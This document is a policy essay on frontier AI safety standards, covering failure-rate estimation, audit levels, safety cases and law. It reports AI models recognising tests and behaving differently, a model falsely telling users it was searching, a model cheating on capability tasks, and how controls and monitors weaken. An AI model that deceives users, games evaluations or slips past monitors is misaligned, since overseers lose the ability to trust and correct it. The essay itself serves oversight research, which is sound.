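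A boundary requirement should list what the system must not be able to reach. People who did not build the barrier should then try to reach those things, using ordinary programs and the strongest model that will run inside it. They should repeat the test for each new model, because a more capable one may find a gap that earlier models missed. The requirement should also limit how long a breach can go unnoticed, because an agent that acts every ten seconds can take about 60,000 actions in a week.

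### Objections to an envelope for general-purpose AI

One objection is that a general-purpose system has no natural envelope. An aircraft is built to fly at certain speeds and altitudes, but a single AI model can write poems, contracts and software. Ziosi and colleagues note that such systems don't fit easily into one regulatory category, and that companies may exploit the definitions to avoid stricter duties. They also see no standard way to list the parts of a system that combines products from several suppliers.

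Regulators drew airspace classes to suit the traffic, and an AI standard could likewise draw its boundaries around uses and permissions. Each envelope would apply to a particular product or installation, as it already does for Fable and Mythos. This answers the claim that no boundary is possible, but there could be thousands of installations to assess. A regulator would probably need a few standard classes, such as "reads company files but can't send anything out", and would still have to decide who is responsible when one supplier's agent calls another's.

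Another objection is that users find uses nobody planned for. Even a careful list of the ways people could misuse a system would have gaps, and Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations don't systematically make one.

Limits on permissions cover many of those gaps because they don't depend on the user's purpose. An agent without access to a bank account can't make a payment, whatever task a user gives it. Permission limits help much less when the harm comes from information, since a user can act on a dangerous answer elsewhere. In those cases, the standard has to rely on filters and on limiting who has access. Operators can also review a random sample of sessions for new uses. If people start using a homework assistant for medical advice, its test results on homework don't support that use, and the operator must either block it or test it.

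Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, poses the hardest problem. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, remove its safeguards and connect it to any tool. The developer can't recall the copies, so it can't return the model to an earlier phase.

A standard could treat publication of the weights as the widest phase. The developer would have to show that the model is safe enough when anyone can use it, without filters and with whatever tools people are likely to add. A standard for hospital systems could still bind a hospital that installed a published model, because the hospital controls the permissions. But neither rule would restrain a criminal who already had a copy.

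The developer may reply that other published models can already do the same things, so one more adds little risk. That can be true, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk can build up unnoticed when developers keep comparing their models with a moving baseline. A fixed limit would prevent this, if someone can determine what it should be. Theft has the same effect as publication, so any phase that depends on keeping a model restricted also needs to require the developer to protect its weights.

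## Measuring rare failures in frontier AI

How well a developer must protect a model's weights depends on how much damage a thief could do with them. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) expresses this kind of dependence with two measurements. A key risk indicator is a measurable stand-in for danger, such as the model's score on a test of hacking skill. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, such as how many conversations a month get past the filters. When the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must reach a corresponding level. If the developer can't meet that level, it must stop development until it can.

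### Working out one pair

The tolerated level of risk links the two measurements. In Campos and colleagues' fictional example, a model that scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, needs security level 3 against theft. That is meant to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent a year. They don't show the calculation behind the pair, but a simple version would be

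chance of the damage in a year = chance that someone steals the model × chance that the thief then causes the damage

With invented numbers and a limit of 1 percent a year, the pairs would look like this.

| Cybench score | Chance that a thief causes the damage | Highest tolerable chance of theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 50% |
| 60% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 25% | 4% |

Setting any two of the risk limit, the capability and the strength of the safeguard determines the third. A company whose security leaves a 10 percent chance of theft could therefore build the 60 percent model but not the 80 percent one. Campos and colleagues expect that developers will usually have to limit capability to suit their safeguards, because they have few safeguards against the most serious risks and capability is easier to adjust.

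The pairing requires an estimate of the likelihood of harm, which Ziosi and colleagues found missing from capability thresholds. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts for the middle column. A panel might decide which tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of success by 10 percentage points, and the developer would build its test from those tasks. Campos and colleagues concede that such links are still hard to establish. If the experts estimate an increase of 10 percentage points and the true increase is 30, the developer will meet its security target but run three times the tolerated risk.

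Safeguards against misuse and accidents raise a further problem, because their control indicators are often failure rates too low to count before release.

### Replaying real conversations

The most direct way to estimate such a rate is to give a new model the questions that people have already asked an older one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes past conversations, removes identifying details, and has the unreleased model respond in place of the old one. It then searches the responses for bad behaviour. The share of bad responses is its forecast for the released model, and it measures the same share after release to check the forecast.

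The blog post *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering models from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. The worst forecasts were wrong by a factor of about ten. The method was better at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. It was right for 92 percent of the behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold with GPT-5.4, according to OpenAI's announcement, also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

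Replay can also uncover behaviour that nobody thought to test for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while telling the user it was searching. OpenAI's automated review of replayed conversations would have found this before release.

These errors would matter if a regulator allowed 10 bad responses in 100,000. A forecast of 8 would be weak evidence that the model complied, and the developer would need a forecast near 1 to allow for a tenfold error. Sample size also limits what replay can show. Even if OpenAI had used all 1.3 million conversations on one model and found no example of some harm, the 95 percent upper limit on that harm's rate would be about 2.3 in a million. A harm that occurs once in 50 million uses is far below that limit. OpenAI presents the method as a supplement to its other safety tests.

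Old conversations also don't fully represent new ones, because people will probably bring harder or riskier tasks to a more capable model. For coding agents, OpenAI has to simulate the results of tool calls, so the forecast depends on how realistic the simulation is.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

Replay estimates the rate of failures that appear in the sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues try to forecast failures that have not appeared yet. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request may produce 999 refusals and one harmful answer. They call the chance of a harmful answer to a particular query its elicitation probability, p. A tester who sends 1,000 queries once each may see no harmful answers, but measuring p for every query shows how likely the riskiest ones were to produce one.

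They convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores follow a simple pattern. The logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls in a straight line as the score rises:

ln(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b

Among n queries, the highest score should be roughly the one that a share of 1/n exceeds. Putting 1/n into the equation gives

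ψₙ = −(ln n + b) / a

and reversing the first formula turns ψₙ back into a probability. (In the paper the sign of b is the other way round at this step, apparently by mistake.) Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test.

For example, suppose the elicitation probability p is 1 in 10,000 for the worst query in 100 and 1 in 1,000 for the worst in 1,000. This means −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. The formula implies that it falls by a quarter again with every further tenfold increase in queries.

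| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 180 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 49 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 18 | Forecast |

To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line to samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and used it to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. In most tests they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which a model can calculate in a single pass without generating thousands of responses.

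In the misuse tests, 86 percent of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, about 72 percent were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about fiftyfold. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Most of these misses must have involved very small probabilities, because the average difference between forecast and truth was less than 0.02. The method underestimated the danger 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of the worst ten.

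They also ran a smaller, more realistic test, sampling real answers to 10,000 queries and checking each answer for a key ingredient. The forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, but just 75 percent of them correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce a harmful answer more than half the time.

The longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six, and a small error in the slope causes a larger forecast error over that distance. This is a bigger jump than Jones and colleagues suggest when they say that reaching billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation. The test queries also came from the same source as the later ones, which won't be true if people change what they ask.

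### Making a model fail more often

Measuring small elicitation probabilities by sampling takes a lot of computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had five small open models each answer 313 harmful requests 10,000 times per request. Without any trick to get past its training, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 percent of the requests when it gave only its single most likely answer, and with 74 percent of them at least once in 10,000 attempts.

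Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by using importance sampling, the technique Lincoln Laboratory used for dangerous aircraft encounters. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activations, the values it calculates while processing text. This version complies with harmful requests more often, so they give each harmful answer a correspondingly smaller weight when estimating the original model's failure rate.

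This method can estimate a harmful-answer rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. With ordinary sampling, a tester who drew 500 answers from a model with that rate would have a 95 percent chance of seeing no harmful ones. In general, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

This method has two drawbacks for a standard. The tester needs access to the model's internal workings, so an outsider can't use it on a closed model without the developer's help. Its estimate also applies to only one exact wording. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a standard would have to specify a range of wordings as well as a topic.

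### Probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate much smaller probabilities, from one in 100,000 down to one in a billion, using only 65,536 runs of a model. They needed a "failure" they could also count by brute force, so they used small models, with one, two or four layers, and chose one particular word or symbol that the model might predict next. The input was random text of a certain kind, such as fragments of Python code or Spanish words. They ran 4.3 billion samples for each model and kind of text to find the true rates.

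Wu and Hilton compared two ways to estimate how often a model produces a rare target word. Importance sampling uses random text altered to make the word more likely. In activation extrapolation, the tester runs the model on ordinary random text, records its activations, and calculates from their distribution how often they would produce the word. Wu and Hilton's main version of activation extrapolation splits each set of activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones, which are realistic only if the two parts vary independently.

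Importance sampling has to find at least one input that causes the failure, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a program that scrambles its input with a cryptographic hash. It is possible to estimate roughly how likely a chosen output is, even though nobody can find an input that produces it. Activation extrapolation might likewise estimate the risk of a failure that no tester has triggered.

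In the researchers' tests, importance sampling was the most accurate method, followed by recombining the activations. Simply fitting a normal distribution (a bell curve) was barely better than guessing the same number every time. However, before scoring the methods, the researchers adjusted each one's estimates using the true rates of other words. A tester working on a real failure wouldn't have those rates.

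*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without that adjustment. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the rarest words, so its estimate was zero. Recombination gave an estimate for every word, but its estimates tended to be too high, especially for the rarest words.

Their own method divides a very rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a large set of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target word, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats the process. If each of nine rounds keeps one in ten, the estimated probability is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. This method was usually less biased than recombination, but its errors varied more from word to word. Recombination did better when the scoring heavily penalised underestimates, because it tended to overestimate,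 which may be preferable for a safety standard.

None of these estimates is ready to be used for approving a product, and Parulekar and Liu say that theirs are not a certification. Their method can reach activations that no real text would produce. Even the "true" rates are uncertain, because a one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, which gives a standard error of 48 percent. The largest model had four layers, and the failure was a single word, whereas an agent would delete a database through a long series of actions.

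### A certificate for a stated failure rate

Levy and Perl propose a certificate for which an authority first sets a failure limit and a range of input variations. The developer then checks the system with two tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which need only the system's inputs and outputs.

RoMA examines one input at a time. For a car's emergency braking system, the input might be a photograph of a pedestrian.

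1. The tester makes many slightly altered copies of the photograph, for example with added glare or noise.
2. The system assigns a confidence to each possible label, and the tester records the highest confidence it gives to a wrong one.
3. The tester checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, and applies a mathematical transformation if they don't.
4. From the mean and standard deviation, the tester calculates how often a score would be high enough to cause a mistake.

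gRoMA repeats this for a random selection of photographs in a category, such as those that show pedestrians. It averages the results and uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for the error of an average, to put a margin around them.

The fourth step allows a small test to produce a very small estimated failure rate. Suppose 100 altered photographs give wrong-label scores with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and a mistake requires a score of 0.50. That is six standard deviations above the mean, so the normal distribution gives a probability of one in a billion. But the highest of 100 scores will typically be only about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimate depends on the assumption that scores follow a normal distribution far beyond the highest one observed.

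A slightly different distribution of scores can greatly change the estimated failure rate. Student's t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom looks much like a normal distribution near the middle but has heavier tails. If the scores followed it, with the same mean and standard deviation, mistakes would occur about 27 times in a million, which is 27,000 times as often as under a normal distribution. With only 100 scores, a standard normality test would usually miss the difference. Experiments on language models are also a reason for caution. Wu and Hilton's bell-curve method performed poorly, and Parulekar and Liu got much better results when they assumed heavier tails. These experiments don't show how camera scores behave, however, because they tested only text models.

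Levy and Perl tested RoMA on neural networks of 300 neurons, trained for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu and small enough for another method to calculate the exact failure probability. RoMA's results differed from the exact ones by less than 1 percent, and it took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. This is useful evidence that RoMA can measure fairly common failures, but not that it can measure failures as rare as one in a billion. If the 1 percent is the absolute difference between the two probabilities, a tool that always reported zero would be just as close for any system that fails less than 1 percent of the time.

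The final margin has its own problem. For a margin of t at 95 percent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires

n = ln(2/0.05) / (2t²)

samples, or about 1.84/t². The square makes small margins extremely expensive.

| Margin or limit | Samples by Hoeffding's inequality | Failure-free trials by the 3/p rule |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 1.8 million | 3,000 |
| One in a million | 1.8 trillion | 3 million |
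| One in a billion | 1.8 million trillion | 3 billion |

Hoeffding's inequality requires such a large sample because it applies to any average of numbers between 0 and 1 and doesn't use the fact that failures are rare. Levy and Perl acknowledge that it is conservative. They say a developer can calculate in advance the sample needed for a margin of one in a billion at 99 percent confidence, but they don't give the number, which is about 2.6 million trillion photographs. Testing that many would take 84 years at a billion a second. Even then, the margin would account only for the choice of photographs, not for an error in the assumed curve.

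The braking example also mixes units. Its target is one failure in a billion hours, but RoMA calculates the chance of a mistake per altered photograph. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 in an hour. If any misread picture could cause a failure, the chance of misreading each one could be no more than about one in 100 trillion. But a car can misread one picture and still brake in time, so the developer also needs a model of how individual mistakes lead to a failure. Levy and Perl describe the procedure for the brake but report no measured failure rate.

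The assumption that scores follow a normal curve often fails for language models. When researchers changed random letters to imitate typing errors, the scores frequently weren't normal even after the transformation. RoMA's estimate was still within 0.17 percentage points of the true rate in one test, but about one in 18 altered sentences caused a mistake there, which is common enough to count directly. Levy and Perl suggest switching to a range of inputs that does produce normal scores, such as sentences with words replaced by others of similar meaning. The assumption would then hold, but the certificate would no longer cover the typing errors that users would still make.

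The regulator's part of the proposal doesn't depend on either tool. A regulator could still publish a failure limit and a range of inputs, then require a system to handle a random sample of those inputs without failing. This test is often practical for a limit such as one in 10,000.

### When a model recognises the test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, reported that this assumption is becoming harder to make. During one experimental OpenAI training run, the rate at which the model recognised that it was being tested rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent.

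Suppose the model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and its behaviour is otherwise unchanged. The measured failure rate would then fall by about 19 percent over the training run, and the developer might mistake this for an improvement. The bias could be much larger for severe harms, since a scenario in which an agent can seize control of a power grid looks more artificial than a request to fix a spreadsheet. If the model recognises 95 percent of such scenarios, the measured rate will be one-twentieth of the true rate. Running more scenarios of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce the bias.

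Replay helps here because its conversations came from real users. Williams and colleagues say that this avoids most of the clues that a conversation is a test. It works less well for the most dangerous situations, which ordinary users rarely create.

### Scores that depend on the rules

A capability score can also change with a decision made after the test. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated in some runs, had a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. If a standard required stronger safeguards at 40 hours, that choice would determine whether the model needed them. The standard would have to specify in advance how to count runs in which the model reached the goal by breaking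 the rules.

Two of those three figures also exceed 16 hours, and METR said in May 2026 that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons longer than that. Once models complete nearly everything in a test, their scores no longer show how much more capable the next model is. A developer using a table like the one above for Cybench would know that a model had passed the last row, but not how much stronger its safeguards should be.

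Replacing the test may also change what a threshold set on the old version means. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared results for seven models that METR had measured with two versions of its tasks. A model with twice the horizon of another on the old version had about 2.3 times its horizon on the new one, with a 95 percent interval of 2.0 to 2.6. Costa estimates that detecting a 10 percent distortion of this kind would take around 31 models measured on both versions. A standards body could test a broad group of models on both versions before retiring the old one.

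Costa's audit also suggests that few independent checks exist. In a selected record of 71 measurements, 52 came from METR's programme. A flaw in METR's tasks could therefore affect most of the public evidence about how capable these models are.

### People who search for failures

A failure rate measures how often a model fails when inputs arrive more or less at random. An attacker instead chooses the inputs, keeps the ones that nearly work and tries again. Levy and Perl exclude such attackers from their certificate, and Jones and colleagues consider only attackers who don't adapt to the model's answers.

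In the forecasting example, the worst of 100,000 queries had a 1 in 49 chance of producing a harmful answer. An ordinary user would probably never type it, but an attacker who found it and sent it 100 times would have an 87 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The attacker's chances depend on how bad the worst query is and how long it takes to find, not on the average over all queries.

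Failure rates can also rise because users share ways to cause failures. Suppose one conversation in 10 million happens to contain a phrase that gets past a filter. If somebody posts the phrase on a forum and one user in 10,000 copies it, the failure rate rises a thousandfold, although the model hasn't changed. A rate measured the week before would have been correct at the time but of little use after the post.

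Testers can still use some of these statistical methods if they count attackers instead of queries. Suppose a developer recruits 60 independent teams, gives each a week to get past the safeguards, and all of them fail. By the 3/p rule, the developer can claim with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one such team in 20 would succeed. The claim applies only to the stated level of skill and effort, so it doesn't cover attackers who are more skilled, take a month, or have help from a newer AI model. Even within those limits, if 1,000 such teams exist, nearly 50 might get through, and any one of them could publish the method. To show that fewer than one team in 1,000 would succeed, the developer would need about 3,000 teams to try and all of them to fail.

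## Checking compliance with a frontier AI standard

If a developer announces that 3,000 teams failed to get past its safeguards, it may be the only party that knows how many teams tried. Independent testing would help, but someone also has to write the standard, approve systems that meet it, monitor them in use and withdraw approval when necessary. Aviation divides these jobs among several organisations.

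| Job | Who does it in aviation | Who could do it for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Write the standard | An RTCA committee, whose document the FAA then adopts | A government agency, or an industry body whose standard an agency adopts |
| Approve a system | The FAA | A government agency (at present, mostly the developer's own managers) |
| Test independently | FAA engineers, or company employees whom the FAA authorises, check the manufacturer's tests | Government institutes such as AISI, or private groups such as METR |
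| Watch the system in use | Manufacturers report faults to the FAA, and a separate agency investigates accidents | The developer's monitoring team, with an auditor who samples its records |
| Withdraw approval | The FAA, which can ground a whole fleet | A government agency, with appeal to a court |

The US government has already held back some frontier models without a published standard to apply. In June 2026 it effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to temporarily withhold GPT-5.6, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules. ARI's August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, calls the criteria for such decisions "unspecified". The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. When it lifted the order in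 November 2020, it specified the software changes and pilot training required before operators could fly the plane again. An AI developer can't fix a fault this way if nobody tells it which requirement it failed.

### What an auditor can conclude at each assurance level

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level describes how much an auditor's conclusion depends on trusting the company. It doesn't rate the company's safety, so an audit at the highest level could still conclude that a system is dangerous.

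| Level | Main access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Queries to the model with its filters on or off, company statements, a few interviews | A three-week test found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out, and anything the company hides |
| AAL-2 | Samples of training logs, computing records, records of decisions, safety cases, interviews across departments | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples, and secret training runs |
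| AAL-3 | The inner workings of every model, continuous monitoring, all relevant staff and their messages about safety | Computing records show no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs, inspection of the hardware, unannounced visits by several teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

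Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

A staged standard would need at least AAL-2 for most of its checks. At that level, auditors confirm that the model customers use is the one they examined, so a developer couldn't quietly replace it with an untested version. They also rerun some of the developer's tests, which can reveal whether it reported only its best results. But a requirement such as "no employee may use the model without monitoring" would need AAL-3, because a developer could leave an unmonitored copy out of the records it gives auditors to sample.

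OpenAI's new assessment programme doesn't fit neatly into one level. On 16 November 2026, the company signed agreements with the outside groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that, depending on the assessment, these groups receive unreleased model versions, source code, training data and information from monitoring systems. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. One claim they will test is that models have not tried to subvert safeguards during internal use.

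That technical access is much deeper than AAL-1 requires, but access to people is narrower. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, so readers at least know that something is missing.

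### Records an auditor could sample

An auditor who reads only a company's safety policy won't notice when staff gradually stop following it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) examines how this could happen at an imaginary developer whose employees use AI agents to write software. The paper bases its example on public documents, so the example doesn't show that this has happened at any real company.

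Carlucci and colleagues describe how controls can weaken together without any of them breaking. Managers grant exceptions to get work done, staff remove alerts that have never caught anything, and agents produce more code for the same number of reviewers. The company may then upgrade the model overnight while the monitor is still tuned to the old one. They suggest records that would reveal such changes.

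| Record | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|
| Share of agent activity that the monitor covers | A new tool or department falls outside it |
| Time from an alert to an intervention | The agent usually finishes before anyone responds |
| Agent-written changes per reviewer, with a sample of reviews to check their quality | The number of changes triples and the number of reviewers doesn't |
| Number and age of exceptions to the permissions | "Temporary" exceptions are a year old |

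Ten reviewers who each work eight hours a day can spend 12 minutes on each change if agents produce 400 a day. If agents start producing 1,200 a day, the reviewers have four minutes for each, but the written policy that a person reviews every change stays the same. Monitoring delays are also easy to overlook. If a monitor takes 30 minutes to raise an alert, an agent that acts every ten seconds will have taken another 180 actions by then.

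The auditor can check a random sample of changes instead of reading all of them. If a sample of 300 contains none that skipped review, the 3/p rule gives 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of all changes did. This works only if the list of changes is complete, so the company must keep records that neither its staff nor its agents can edit. Because publishing every detail could help an attacker find gaps in the monitoring, Carlucci and colleagues recommend publishing summaries and giving the full data to a designated auditor in confidence.

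They also found that the published safety frameworks name somebody who can widen a model's deployment but nobody who can narrow it. A developer may have privately given someone the authority to narrow it. A staged standard would have to require developers to do so, because returning to an earlier phase requires a particular person who can order it at any hour.

### How a safety case carries evidence into the next phase

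*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as applying to a given context. In a staged standard, that context is the phase's operating envelope. When the phase changes, the developer has to go through the argument again and decide which evidence still applies.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to mark incoming letters as urgent or routine. In the first phase, a nurse reads every letter anyway. In the second, nurses immediately read the letters marked urgent and leave those marked routine for a week. After 20,000 letters in the first phase, no patient has come to harm. The model marked ten urgent letters as routine, and a nurse caught all ten.

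| Evidence from the first phase | Use in the second phase |
|---|---|
| No patient came to harm | None, because the nurses who prevented the harm will no longer read every letter |
| The model missed ten urgent letters in 20,000 | Still valid, if the model and the kinds of letter stay the same |
| Nurses caught every mistake | Valid only for letters that they still read promptly |

The developer would therefore carry forward the error rate of one in 2,000 letters and the log behind it. The hospital would have to either accept a week's delay for one letter in 2,000 or add a check, such as a second model that looks for missed urgent letters. If the developer retrains the model, the second row also needs new evidence. A well-organised safety case links each claim to its evidence and assumptions, so reviewers can see which parts a change affects.

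OpenAI has begun to apply safety cases to training, which comes before any of these phases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on 28 September 2026, states that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Several senior managers would review the case, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

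The guidelines also recommend write-once storage for records of agents' actions, and a limit on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before the developer stops the run (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). They don't cover deployment, which would need a different argument because OpenAI relies mainly on sealed test environments and monitoring during training, and depends more on the model's own behaviour as it gains access. The fact that a sealed environment held for three months is weak evidence of what the model would do outside it.

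OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Carlucci and colleagues explain that this is partly because analysts have no agreed way to break a loss of control into steps with measurable probabilities, and no past catastrophes from which to estimate a rate.

Safety cases can also fail in industries that have long used them. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case, finished in 2005, had left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", according to Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The people working on it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Nancy Leveson, an MIT safety engineer, warned in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and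 Regulation* (2011) that people whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports that conclusion.

To reduce this bias, a standard could require that a separate team be paid to argue that the system is unsafe. The developer would have to answer in writing. The standard could also prohibit starting a phase while any serious hazard remains unclassified. Both rules could have been applied to the Nimrod without new science.

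### What the law requires in December 2026

The main frontier AI laws still mostly regulate process, and none states how often a system may fail. Levy and Perl found the same pattern early in the year.

| Rule | Main duties | Who first decides how much risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Test the most capable general-purpose models, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models | The developer, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office |
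| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Write a safety framework with criteria for acceptable risk and judge each model against them | The developer, under the same supervision |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report incidents within 72 hours | The developer |
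| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a safety framework | The developer |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Maintain internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | The company |

ARI concludes that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. That fairly describes the three American states' laws. EU law goes further by requiring developers to reduce risks as well as describe them, but a company and the AI Office could still disagree about how much reduction is enough.

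Two Californian bills deal with who checks AI systems, though neither proposed a failure rate. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and a developer could have used the certificate as a defence if an injured person sued. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct.

Europe's incident reports may also leave out events that a standard would need to count. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the duty to report depends on one legal definition, whose scope is uncertain. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so an agent's failed attempt to damage a hospital's network might not count. Under the ETOPS rules, by contrast, manufacturers report a backup power failure even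 when the aircraft didn't need the backup. LawAI notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the reason.

### What the standards bodies have produced

Formal standards bodies have focused on other AI systems or on company processes. The European Commission asked CEN-CENELEC's Joint Technical Committee 21 for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act has separate rules for frontier models. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites it as an influence, but a company could meet the standard with a model that often fails.

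NIST, the American standards institute, published the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in January 2025. The draft recommends that developers set their own limits for the risk of misuse and measure their models against them. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't supply the limits.

Carlucci and colleagues wrote in 2026 that general-purpose AI had no established risk-management standard. According to Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could develop a standard, as RTCA does in aviation, but someone else would still have to approve systems and enforce the standard.

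### Two proposals for binding rules

ARI's blueprint would put a federal regulator in charge of the standard and make compliance compulsory. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a separate proposal in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that AI is advancing much faster than political institutions can respond. He wrote that frontier models, "like airplanes, should be required to go through technical testing and auditing" (quoted in Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). He extended the proposal on 30 November.

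| Question | ARI | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers do the rules cover? | Those that train a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and spend at least $100 million a year on training | Those whose models exceed a computing threshold |
| Who tests? | The government at first, later with accredited private firms | Government agencies or licensed private firms |
| How can the government stop a model? | An emergency order, which lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it | Power to block or reverse the release of models that fail, and in some cases to block training |
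| How do the rules deal with AI that speeds up AI research? | Quarterly reports, and a report within four business days of a major change | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build later ones |

Both proposals would let states pass stricter laws and would leave companies liable for harm even if they followed the rules. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports these parts of Amodei's plan.

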